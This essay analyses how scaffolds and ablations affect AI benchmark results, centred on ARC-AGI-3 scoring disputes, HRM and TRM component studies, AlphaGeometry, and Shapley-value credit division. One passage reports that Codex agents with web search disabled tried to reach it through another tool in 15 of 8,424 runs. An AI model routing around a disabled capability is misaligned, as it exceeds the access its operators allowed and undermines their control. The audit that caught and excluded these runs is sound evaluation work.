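A list of tools can also point to a strategy. A path-finding function, for example, suggests that there are paths to find. Even a code interpreter, one of the most general tools, suits ARC-AGI-3 unusually well because its small, deterministic grids are easy to simulate.

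A rule about when to restart a level can also contain built-in knowledge. Suppose a person needs 20 actions for a level. An agent makes an early mistake that it cannot undo, loses after 30 actions, restarts, and then wins in 20. Restarting counts as an action, and the count carries over between attempts, so the agent has used 51 actions and scores (20 ÷ 51)², or 15%. If it had noticed the mistake after 10 actions and restarted at once, it would have used 31 and scored 42%. But restarting too readily throws away good positions, so someone has to judge when a restart is worthwhile, and a designer who writes a fixed restart rule has made that judgment for the agent.

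People can disagree about which kind of scaffold they are looking at. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Symbolica released a scaffold in which one copy of the model makes the plan and sends other copies to play and report back. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, Hacker News user lairv passed on the developers' claim that the scaffold was not specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and that anyone could see this from the prompts. Both may have been partly right, since a scaffold can divide work in a way that suits many tasks but use prompts written for one.

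### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize excluded custom scaffolds from its official leaderboard and gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It wanted to measure what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. The foundation compared this to a person walking into its testing center without having heard of the games.

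*ARC-AGI-3* supports the decision with an experiment. ARC Prize hired researchers to develop general scaffolds using three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a scaffold that lets the model write Python code to search the record of everything it has done. This scaffold raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

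The foundation concluded that models could evidently read the grids, since one of them could win with the right scaffold. It also concluded that specially engineered scaffolds were unsuitable for measuring progress, because their gains on familiar games did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

The first conclusion is sound, but the example is poor support for the second. TR87 was not among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the jump to 97.1% was itself a gain on an unfamiliar game. The failure on BP35 also doesn't show that the scaffold was tailored to particular games. The Duke scaffold may be a general aid that solves the lack of memory but not other problems.

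By late July, the official record stood at 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. On July 29, OpenAI explained that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. It kept only the moves and the brief notes that went with them, so the model could see what it had done but not why. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. Each 64 by 64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 40 past grids.

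OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cutoff with compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI didn't publish a score for either setting alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 got their scores on different games and with different scaffolds, though some coverage treated the result as a win over Opus 5. ARC Prize responded that it used one standardized setup, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about whether ARC Prize had run OpenAI's model through an older interface with fewer features. If it had, the standardized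 setup may have disadvantaged some models more than others.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two scaffolds. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the provider's scaffold, which retains private reasoning and uses compaction, though at a different reasoning setting. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. ARC Prize concluded that the standard scaffold shows how models compare under identical minimal conditions, while the provider's shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The foundation now reports and labels both scores.

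Astra needed both the memory in its scaffold and the ability to use it. Some readers credited the scaffold alone, as in the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But the scaffold cannot explain the score by itself, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in July and reached only 38.3%, although that was on the public games.

Later models show the same gap. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those in an account of its December results by Faisal.

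| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 70.3% | 100% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's main results table and was presumably obtained with the provider's scaffold, since Faisal reports 81.2% as the model's standard score. With the providers' scaffolds, all four models score within 2.5 points of each other, too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. With the standard scaffold, their scores span more than 30 points, and Fable 5.2 moves ahead of GPT-6.2.

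### Should testers strip the scaffold away?

ARC Prize argues for a minimal scaffold because the benchmark is meant to test the AI system, not the people who prepared it. If engineers spend months tailoring software to these games, the score partly measures the engineers. Someone who uses the model for a different task won't have that software and may be disappointed. The foundation also argues that a truly general intelligence would not need anyone to prepare it for each new kind of problem.

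Tailored scaffolds had nearly solved the public games by the end of July. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which mostly lists results the foundation has not verified, shows one called Tycho at 100%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe another, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, as having models "play like physicists". The model decides what the objects on the grid are, writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With this scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%, compared with 13.3% in the official setup. The developers used more reasoning effort to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. This inflates the figure somewhat, but reruns alone seem unlikely to account for the 82-point gap.

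Schema's designers supplied a method of investigation well suited to games with hidden rules and no randomness, but they didn't include the rules of any game. The high score is therefore good evidence that Sol can carry out such an investigation when someone lays out the steps, but much weaker evidence that Sol would think of investigating that way, which is part of what ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test.

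One argument against stripping away the scaffold is that a bare model is hard to define. Any test has to include a prompt, a way of presenting the grid, and a rule about how much of its own past the model can see. ARC Prize chose all of these for the official scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* also acknowledges that a company may be running its own tools behind the interface, where testers cannot see them, so even the minimal setup may have tested a model along with unknown software.

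OpenAI adds that it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products. Removing that reasoning puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for and that few customers will encounter. It also makes the comparison with people less fair. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it aims to give humans and AI systems the same procedure, and the people who played in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. This argument supports letting models keep their reasoning, but not giving them a code interpreter, which the human players did not have.

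OpenAI has a commercial interest in its recommended settings, which are features of an interface it sells. The provider's scaffold also has the drawback that outsiders, even ARC Prize, can't see the reasoning it carries forward. With the standard scaffold, anyone can read the model's notes and see what it had worked out by a certain move.

OpenAI has the better argument on memory. The objection to custom scaffolds is that they add the designers' knowledge of the games, but retained reasoning contains only what the model worked out while playing. As far as outsiders can tell, then, the designers' knowledge did not inflate Astra's 99.9%. The standard score measures something narrower, which is how well a model can write notes for a copy of itself that has no other memory. This skill is useful for long projects, and the table suggests that Fable 5.2 is better at it than GPT-6.2.

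### One agent in three environments

Memory is a fairly easy case because it contains no advice. Rodionov studied a harder case, instructions about how to work, using EnvTraverse, a framework that connects an unchanged agent to different environments. The environments were the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games; AGI Maze, a collection of 106 mazes with hidden walls; and Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 practical command-line tasks. The agent was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, run with either of two models at two levels of reasoning effort.

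Rodionov compared two versions of the agent that differed in one short instruction. The baseline instruction was "Continue working until you have completed your task." The other was to continue as long as the agent could proceed confidently, and to stop and report back if it ran into a problem or felt unsure. Nobody read the reports; instead, whenever the agent stopped, a script sent it a message restating the goal, with a suggestion to reread the description if necessary and an instruction to carry on.

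This raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and effort level. The maze score rose in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, while Terminal-Bench results ranged from 1.5 points worse to 2.3 points better. Rodionov had developed the instruction by experimenting on ARC-AGI-3, so some of the gain there may come from tuning. He did not use the mazes to choose the instruction, so the maze results are cleaner evidence that it is general.

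Rodionov also ran an older agent designed for ARC-AGI-3. It organizes observations by level and attempt, requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works, and handles restarts itself. It contains no rules for any specific game, and the general agent could have done all of this with the information and tools it had. To see how much the restarts mattered, Rodionov added only automatic restarts to the stop-and-report version. The agent had to report whenever it lost, and a script restarted the level.

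| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted restarts | Specialized agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-5.5, high** | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| **GPT-5.5, extra high** | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high** | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum** | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The scripted restarts recovered between 34% and 60% of the specialized agent's lead over the stop-and-report version. The agent's description of the environment already included the rule to restart after losing and avoid restarting otherwise, so the script added no information and only ensured that the agent followed the rule. The script also gave the agent a break and a reminder of its goal after each loss, which may have helped as much as the restart itself.

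The agents that scored higher also used more computation. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, scripted restarts tripled the cost, so the extra computation may explain the improvement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, restarts raised the cost by only 5% to 11%, which makes that explanation less likely. Rodionov doesn't claim to have separated the effect of the restarts from that of the extra computation, and most of the averages are based on only three runs.

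The specialized agent's lead over the stop-and-report version shrinks from 18 points with the weakest setup to 7 with the strongest. This fits the idea, in the spirit of Sutton's essay, that better models need less help from designers, but a model that already scores 91% has little room to improve. The specialized scaffold closed 28% of the gap to a perfect score in the weakest setup and 76% in the strongest, so it is too early to conclude that such scaffolds are becoming irrelevant.

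The maze results also suggest that a model may not make good use of what it has. Some agents first solved seven practice mazes with the maps visible. This practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores on the real mazes. At extra-high effort, the baseline version's score fell from 63% to 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol did better after practice at one effort level and had mixed results at the other.

The study also shows how hard it is to know what a scaffold contains. Rodionov had turned off web search, but Codex could still reach it through another tool. An audit found that agents had tried to use this route in 15 of 8,424 runs, and Rodionov excluded every batch of results that contained such a run.

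### Tools and notation a model makes for itself

Models also build parts of their own scaffold. ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in an experimental setup called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code while playing. The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote maze_solver.py to find its way, then added a program with rules for combat and another that predicted where the patrols would go. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened. For longer games, Astra built small software libraries.

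The scaffold accounts for only part of the result, because its designers supplied a place to run code but not the program that predicted patrols. Without a place to run code, Astra would have had to do the same calculations in its own reasoning. Its ability to program came from pretraining and post-training, and the facts about patrols came from the game. ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG scores as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

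Astra needed less help to develop its shorthand for tracking a game, since the standard scaffold only gave it a place for notes. It recorded its plans, where the controls were on the grid, and what each one did. Having to remember everything through notes may have encouraged Astra to compress them this way. It wasn't the first model to do this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July and worked out equations for reflections by itself.

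Marcus has argued for years that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world, and he was delighted that Astra makes them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key unknown is how robust this ability is, and complained that outsiders still know little about how the system works. A notation made for small, fully visible grids might not transfer to a messier problem. The notes also don't show whether Astra learned to write them from ordinary code and mathematics in its training data or from practice on similar games.

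Whether a model makes and keeps tools can depend on the scaffold. Karten's *Continual Harness* compares two scaffolds that ran the same model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the public games. Both let the model run code and save reusable routines, called skills. The Continual Harness scaffold also has a Refiner, which periodically rereads the record of the game and updates the model's skills, notes and prompt. With this scaffold, 62% of the model's actions came from saved skills. With the other, Hermes, the model repeatedly wrote similar programs and threw them away, and only 0.07% of its tool calls saved anything.

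The model scored 20.5% with Continual Harness and 8.3% with Hermes, although it completed fewer levels with Continual Harness (64 compared with 70). It scored higher because it used fewer actions on the levels it completed, about 1.5 times as many as a person, compared with 15 times with Hermes. That gap is partly due to a rule that Continual Harness, but not Hermes, had to stop after exceeding five times the human number of actions. The rule hardly affects the scores, because a level that takes more than five times the human number earns less than 4%.

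The skills in Continual Harness count as learned because the model worked them out from the game, but the habit of saving and revising them was largely built in. Karten's team made three changes to the scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, such as triggering the Refiner whenever the player lost or reached a new level. These changes contain no information about what any game requires, but they rely on the games having levels.

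### From the scaffold into the model

Good ideas in a scaffold tend to move into the model itself. The best-known example is step-by-step reasoning. In 2022 researchers discovered that language models solve more problems when a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this began as an outside technique for getting better results from GPT-3, became an internal project at OpenAI, and was released to the public in o1, a model that reasons without being asked. The foundation expects the best general ideas from today's scaffolds to be built into models too.

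Designers had the idea of step-by-step reasoning in both cases, but GPT-3 depended on the prompt to do it, whereas o1 learned the behavior in training and carries it in its weights.

Training can turn a routine that the scaffold once had to prompt into one the model does without prompting, and managing long histories may be partway through this change. *KARL* describes a document-searching agent that was trained to summarize its own work, and most of its improvement came from better summaries. Frieder describes software that records exactly what the agents do inside their scaffold, so that the developer can train the model further on the records. In one of the selected entries for each contest, the model's weights came from reinforcement learning.

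A minimal scaffold therefore removes less from a model today than it would have a few years ago. When scores under the standard scaffold rise from year to year, part of the rise may come from techniques that earlier testers would have excluded as outside help.

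## Ablation: removing a part to see what it did

An ablation measures what a part of a system contributes by subtraction:

contribution = score with the part − score without it

The result of an ablation depends on what, if anything, replaces the removed part. Suppose a chess program looks up its first moves in a table of openings and uses search for the rest of the game. If an engineer deletes the table and the program has no other way to choose a first move, it forfeits every game, and the table seems essential. If the engineer lets the search choose the opening moves too, the program may play only slightly worse. Both results are correct, but deleting a part shows whether the rest of the system depends on it, while replacing it with a plain equivalent shows whether its design works better than an ordinary one.

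The timing of the removal also matters. Taking the table out of a finished program shows how much that program relies on it. But if the program learns by playing, the engineer could remove the table before training, and the program might learn decent openings by itself. Removal at test time takes much less computing because it requires no new training run, but it can make a part look more necessary than it is, since the rest of the system had no chance to adapt.

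### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving network with 27 million weights and no pretraining. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize gives this score as 41%), compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. They credited a design inspired by the brain, with a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed computation. The fast module runs for several steps, then the slow module updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point.

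HRM also has several less well-known parts. An outer loop feeds the model's internal state back into it for up to 16 passes, and after each pass the model estimates whether to stop. During training, it gets feedback on its answer after every pass. The developers also made up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating, flipping and recoloring it, then used voting to combine the model's answers to the copies.

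Wang and colleagues compared HRM with an ordinary transformer in the same training setup, and HRM scored more than twice as high. However, the transformer also lacked the mechanism for deciding how many passes to make, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

ARC Prize examined the parts separately in August 2025. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first confirmed that the model worked, with 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, then reported these experiments on the public ones:

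| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | At most about 5 points lower |
| Two passes through the outer loop instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Always 16 passes, instead of letting the model decide when to stop | Lower by a few points at most |
| Training only on the evaluation tasks' examples | 31% instead of 41% |
| 30 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best result |

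The two modules, which had attracted most of the attention, made little difference. With a single pass, the transformer did as well as HRM. ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer's settings, and HRM used more computation. Both favor HRM, so a fairer test might have found an even smaller gap. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, got a similar result when they removed the slow module and doubled the fast one from four layers to eight. Their version did as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

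The outer loop mattered much more, mainly during training. A model that ARC Prize trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one pass. Extra passes at test time added less. Removing the loop only from the finished model would therefore have made it look much less important than it was.

These experiments show how much the loop helps but not how. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM through individual Sudokus and found that the error typically stayed flat for many passes, then dropped to zero at once. It fell smoothly only when averaged over many puzzles. They concluded that the loop gives the model more chances to guess. They then gave it more guesses, by varying the input and using several saved versions of the model, and added easier puzzles to its training.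 Together, these changes raised accuracy from 54.5% to 96.9%.

HRM normally trained on examples from 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks, though it never saw the answers to their test questions. When it trained without the other 560 tasks, it kept about three-quarters of its score. This removed only some of the learning from other tasks, because HRM could still transfer what it learned between the 400 evaluation tasks. ARC Prize guessed that training on each task alone would give a score of about 21%, but didn't have time to check. If that guess is right, learning from other tasks accounts for about half of HRM's score. That is a larger benefit than ARC Prize suggested when it concluded that the benefits were limited and compared HRM to Liao and Gu's solver, which trains on one puzzle at a time.

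A part can also matter for one kind of task and not for another. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared HRM with a network that doesn't loop. Their scores on ARC-AGI-1 were fairly close, at 40.3% for HRM and 33.5% for the other network. The gaps were much larger on hard Sudokus (50.0% and 18.3%) and mazes (71.1% and 8.0%). A study that used only ARC puzzles would have missed most of the benefit of looping.

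### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) introduced a simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one small network and drops the brain-based justification. TRM scored 87.4% on the hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Going back to two separate networks doubled TRM's size and lowered its score to 82.4%. A version of TRM with 7 million weights reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Chollet and colleagues.

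In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) took a published copy of TRM and removed parts of its test procedure. The model scored 40.00% with voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and 29.25% with one attempt at the original puzzle. Voting therefore added 10.75 points, over a quarter of the full score.

Along with the input grid, the model receives a code that identifies the puzzle. When the researchers replaced this code with a blank or with another puzzle's code, the score fell to zero.

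The model doesn't see a puzzle's worked examples at test time. It gets only the input grid and the identifier, so the identifier is its only way of knowing which rule to apply. A person who saw the test grid without the examples would also score close to zero. The result shows that this trained model can't do without identifiers, but not whether the design needs them. Testing that would require training a model that receives the examples instead. HRM, which uses identifiers in the same way, provides some evidence. Its developers told ARC Prize that they had tried showing the model examples in earlier versions. This worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but identifiers worked much better on the small ARC dataset. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments.

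The identifiers also make TRM much larger than "tiny" suggests. Each one points to a list of numbers, stored in a table, that the model learns during training. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) counts about 449 million numbers in this table, compared with 7 million weights in TRM's network and 27 million in HRM's. The usual figure of 7 million for TRM therefore leaves out over 98% of the numbers it learned. Much of TRM's knowledge about particular puzzles may be in the table, and TRM cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifier wasn't part of its training.

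TRM also shows how replacing a part can reverse an ablation's conclusion. The model keeps two internal states, one for its current answer and one for its working. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments, merging them into one lowered the Sudoku score from 87.4% to 71.9%, so the second state seemed essential. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) also uses a single state but changes how it updates. Some parts of the state take on new values at once, while others average them with old values and change slowly. The model reads its answer only from the slow parts. This version scored 92.1%, compared with 88.3% for a retuned TRM.

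When Glass and colleagues switched off the averaging, their model solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones. The second state had apparently helped because it changed slowly, which made it harder for the network to memorize the training puzzles. Averaging had the same effect without a second state.

### Removing the learned part

HRM's developers credited its design for its performance, but ablations indicated that much of the performance came from its training. Researchers can run the opposite test on AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, by removing the learned part to see what the hand-written part does alone.

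The hand-written part is a deduction engine. It starts from the facts in a problem and applies rules of geometry and algebra until it proves the result or runs out of new conclusions. Many proofs also need a point that isn't in the original diagram, such as the midpoint of a side. When the engine gets stuck, a language model suggests a point to add, and the engine tries again.

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The engine alone solved 14, while the previous best program solved 10. With the language model, the system solved 25. They also replaced the language model with hand-written rules for adding points, and this version solved 18 with a comparable amount of computation. The system with the language model therefore solved 11 more problems than the engine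 alone, but 7 more than the version with hand-written rules.

Almost two years later, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a solver with no neural network and found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's proofs. Their results, reported in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, make the language model look less impressive.

| Source of extra points | Trinh and colleagues | Duan and colleagues |
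| --- | --- | --- |
| **None** | 14 | 15 |
| **GPT-4** | 15 | |
| **Random choice** | | 25 |
| **Hand-written rules** | 18 | 28 |
| **AlphaGeometry's language model** | 25 | 24, after the correction |

The earlier rules were fixed templates, while the new ones use the diagram's coordinates to look for promising points, such as where three lines happen to meet. Even random points matched AlphaGeometry. On a larger set of 409 problems, most of them harder, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random points 50% and the new rules 64%.

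The language model may still have been useful. Duan and colleagues also rewrote the engine, making it about 20 times faster and able to handle proofs that define the same point in two ways. They did not report testing AlphaGeometry's language model with the new engine. On the larger set, they also had to limit AlphaGeometry's search to fit the available time. Their results do show that these problems can be solved without a learned sense of where to add points, although a reader could easily have concluded the opposite from the original ablation.

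The follow-up system, AlphaGeometry2, solved all 30 problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes both a much faster engine and a stronger language model. Without separate tests, the total doesn't show how much each improvement contributed.

The scores also make the hand-written and learned parts look more separate than they are. AlphaGeometry's language model learned from 100 million proofs that the deduction engine had generated from random diagrams, so removing the model also removes knowledge that came partly from the hand-written rules. An ablation can show which component holds the knowledge a system needs, but not where that knowledge came from.

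### How ablations mislead

A common mistake is to match the size of two systems but not their computation. Neri and colleagues tested whether HRM would benefit from a third internal state, and kept the number of weights the same. But the new version ran its lower network 24 times per pass through the outer loop, compared with 4 in the original. If it had scored higher, the extra computation could have been the reason. Their resources allowed so little training that every version solved almost no puzzles, so the comparison left the question open. We can learn little about what a part would do in a working system by removing it from one that doesn't work yet.

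Settings that suit the full system may also not suit the version without the part. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a looping model to fill in missing operators in calculations, and varied only which of its repeated steps the training traced errors back through. The model solved 71% of problems with results larger than any in its training under one setting, and 18% under another that covered the same number of steps. These were single runs, but the gap is larger than most of the effects in this section. If an ablated system gets the worse setting, the resulting drop in performance will look like an effect of removing the part.

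The result also depends on when in training the models are compared. Glass and colleagues tuned both TRM and their single-state version of it. The single-state version led on Sudoku by 3.8 points when they compared each model at its best. By the end of training, the lead was 13.9 points because TRM had deteriorated.

One part can also make up for the loss of another. AlphaGeometry's language model trained first on all 100 million proofs, then again on the 9 million that involve adding points. The full system solved 25 problems. It solved 21 without the first stage and 23 without the second. These losses add up to 6, but removing the language model altogether reduced the total by 11. Both stages included the 9 million most relevant proofs, so the model still trained on them when either stage was missing. Removing parts one at a time will underestimate how much such a pair contributes, and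 detecting the overlap requires removing both together.

Researchers can only remove parts they have thought of. In reinforcement learning, for example, an algorithm called PPO had outperformed an earlier one, TRPO. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of PPO's advantage to details that appeared only in the code or that papers had mentioned as minor additions. These details also changed how the algorithms behaved. Researchers who compared the published ideas and ignored the code would have attributed PPO's advantage to the wrong cause.

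Glass and colleagues found a similar problem in TRM's maze data. The original code made extra training mazes by rotating and mirroring existing ones, along with their solutions. Many mazes have several equally short paths, and the dataset uses a fixed rule to choose one. After a maze was rotated or mirrored, the marked path often broke that rule, so the model learned from answers that the test would count as wrong. TRM scored 84.6% without the extra mazes and 11.7% with them. An ablation would have suggested that extra mazes greatly lower the score. After Glass and colleagues corrected the paths, TRM scored 94.5% with the extra mazes.

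## Dividing credit among parts that interact

People often ask how much of an agent's score is due to the model and how much to the scaffold, which is more than an ablation can show. The question has a single clear answer only if each part adds the same amount whatever the other parts are.

### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 paper reprinted in 2006, the geneticist Richard Lewontin imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, we can't tell who did more by comparing the amounts of brick and mortar.

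Lewontin was writing about genes and environment. A plant can't grow without an environment, so we can't say how many inches of its height come from its genes and how many from the soil. A language model and its scaffold are in much the same position. Each would score zero alone, because the model would never receive the task and the scaffold would have nothing to run.

This difficulty arises when several causes work together to produce one result, and some questions about causes avoid it. Lewontin points out that a disorder may come from a single rare gene in one patient and from many ordinary genes and the environment in another, and that evidence can in principle tell the two cases apart. Likewise, if a filter blocked an answer before the user saw it, the refusal came from the filter.

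*Apportioning causal responsibility*, a 1988 essay by the philosopher Elliott Sober, gives an example from physics in which causes act together and we can still divide the credit. A particle's acceleration may be due partly to gravity and partly to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. Neither calculation depends on the other, and the forces add. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 units and electricity alone by 2 in the same direction, it accelerates by 5, of which 3 are due to gravity. By contrast, we have no law for calculating how tall a corn plant's genes would make it by themselves.

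Sober concluded that different sciences understand the problem differently. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, disagrees and proposes one definition for all of them:

strength of a cause = effect with the cause − effect with a stated alternative

Everything else relevant has to stay the same. Under this definition, we can say how much taller a plant is than it would have been with a cheaper fertilizer, but not how much of its height is due to fertilizer.

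How much credit a part gets depends on the alternative it is compared with. In Northcott's example, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty, and Watson would have fired if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with no shot at all, but none compared with Watson's shot. Both statements are true, and they only seem to conflict if we leave out the comparison. Similarly, a scaffold may add 40 points compared with a bare prompt and nothing compared with a competitor's scaffold.

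How much one part contributes can depend on the other parts of the system. Researchers call this an interaction, and it makes the total credit hard to divide among the parts.

### Splitting one gain

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the problem. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning it does before acting. ARC Prize used both the standard scaffold and the provider's, which also keeps the model's private reasoning.

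| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score rises from 35.2% with no effort and the standard scaffold to 98.6% with maximum effort and the provider's scaffold, a gain of 63.4 points. Raising the effort first adds 27.5 points, and changing the scaffold then adds 35.9. If we change the scaffold first, that adds 61.5 points, and raising the effort then adds 1.9. Both orders add up to 63.4, so we have no arithmetical reason to prefer either one.

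The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the parts could be added:

effort: (27.5 + 1.9) ÷ 2 = 14.7 points

scaffold: (61.5 + 35.9) ÷ 2 = 48.7 points

*Compositional RL* (2026), which uses this method to divide credit among cooperating language models, notes that it is the only rule that meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the full gain, interchangeable parts must get equal shares, and a part that never changes the result must get nothing. Shares must also combine in the same way as scores, so a part's share of the average score on two tests is the average of its shares on each.

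Those are sensible requirements for dividing a reward fairly, but the table is more useful than the shares for choosing settings. Maximum effort would add 27.5 points with the standard scaffold and 1.9 with the provider's, so nobody who runs Astra will see effort add 14.7 points.

The shares also depend on the starting point. If we start from low effort instead of none, the total gain is 81.1 points and the share for effort rises from 14.7 to 22.9, because Astra did much worse with low effort than with none on the standard scaffold. More effort doesn't steadily raise the score on the provider's scaffold either, since the best result came at high effort, not maximum. ARC Prize gives one score for each setting, with no repeats, so we can't tell how much of this variation is chance.

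The 48.7 points for the scaffold also do not measure how much knowledge its designers put in, since much of what it supplies is the model's own earlier reasoning.

### More than two parts

With more parts, the number of combinations grows quickly. Three parts have 8 combinations and four have 16. The Shapley value uses all of them:

share of a part = average, over all orders, of what it adds when it joins

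*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) applied this to agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The researchers wanted to know which skills accounted for the agents' improvement after reinforcement learning. They divided each agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and giving the final answer. They then assigned each role to either the trained model or the original model it was trained from, and tried all 16 combinations on the same 1,000 questions. In one combination, the trained model did the reasoning and gave the final answer, while the original decided when to search and wrote the queries.

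For one model with 7 billion weights, training raised accuracy from 25.5% to 48.2%. Reasoning got 40% of the credit, the final answer 38%, query writing 13%, and the decision to search 9%. Query writing got at most 16% for any model, which is surprising for agents trained to search. Another test gave similar results for two of the agents. Giving the original model the passages that the trained agent had found added at most 3 points, while letting the trained agent do the reasoning added 11 to 22.

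The 38% for the final answer is correct for the strict test, which accepted only exact matches. When Chandradevan and colleagues scored the answers more leniently, that share fell to −5%. The trained model's advantage in this role therefore came from putting its answers in the required form, not from being better at finding the answer in what it had read.

A negative share means that, on average, the trained model did worse than the original in that role. On one set of questions, reasoning's share was −23% for a small model that had improved overall. Percentages like these can't be parts of a whole, even though they add up to 100.

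Averaging over orders does fix one problem with single ablations, which is that they can undercount the contributions of overlapping parts. Removing AlphaGeometry's two overlapping training stages one at a time accounted for only 6 of the 11 problems that its language model added. The Shapley shares of the two stages are 6.5 and 4.5, which add up to 11, because each stage gets credit for what it would add without the other as well as for what it adds when the other is already in place.

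### Interaction depends on the scale

Effort adds 27.5 points to Astra's score with one scaffold and 1.9 with the other. This difference may be due more to the upper limit of the test than to an interaction between effort and scaffold, because a system that already scores 96.7% can gain at most 3.3 points.

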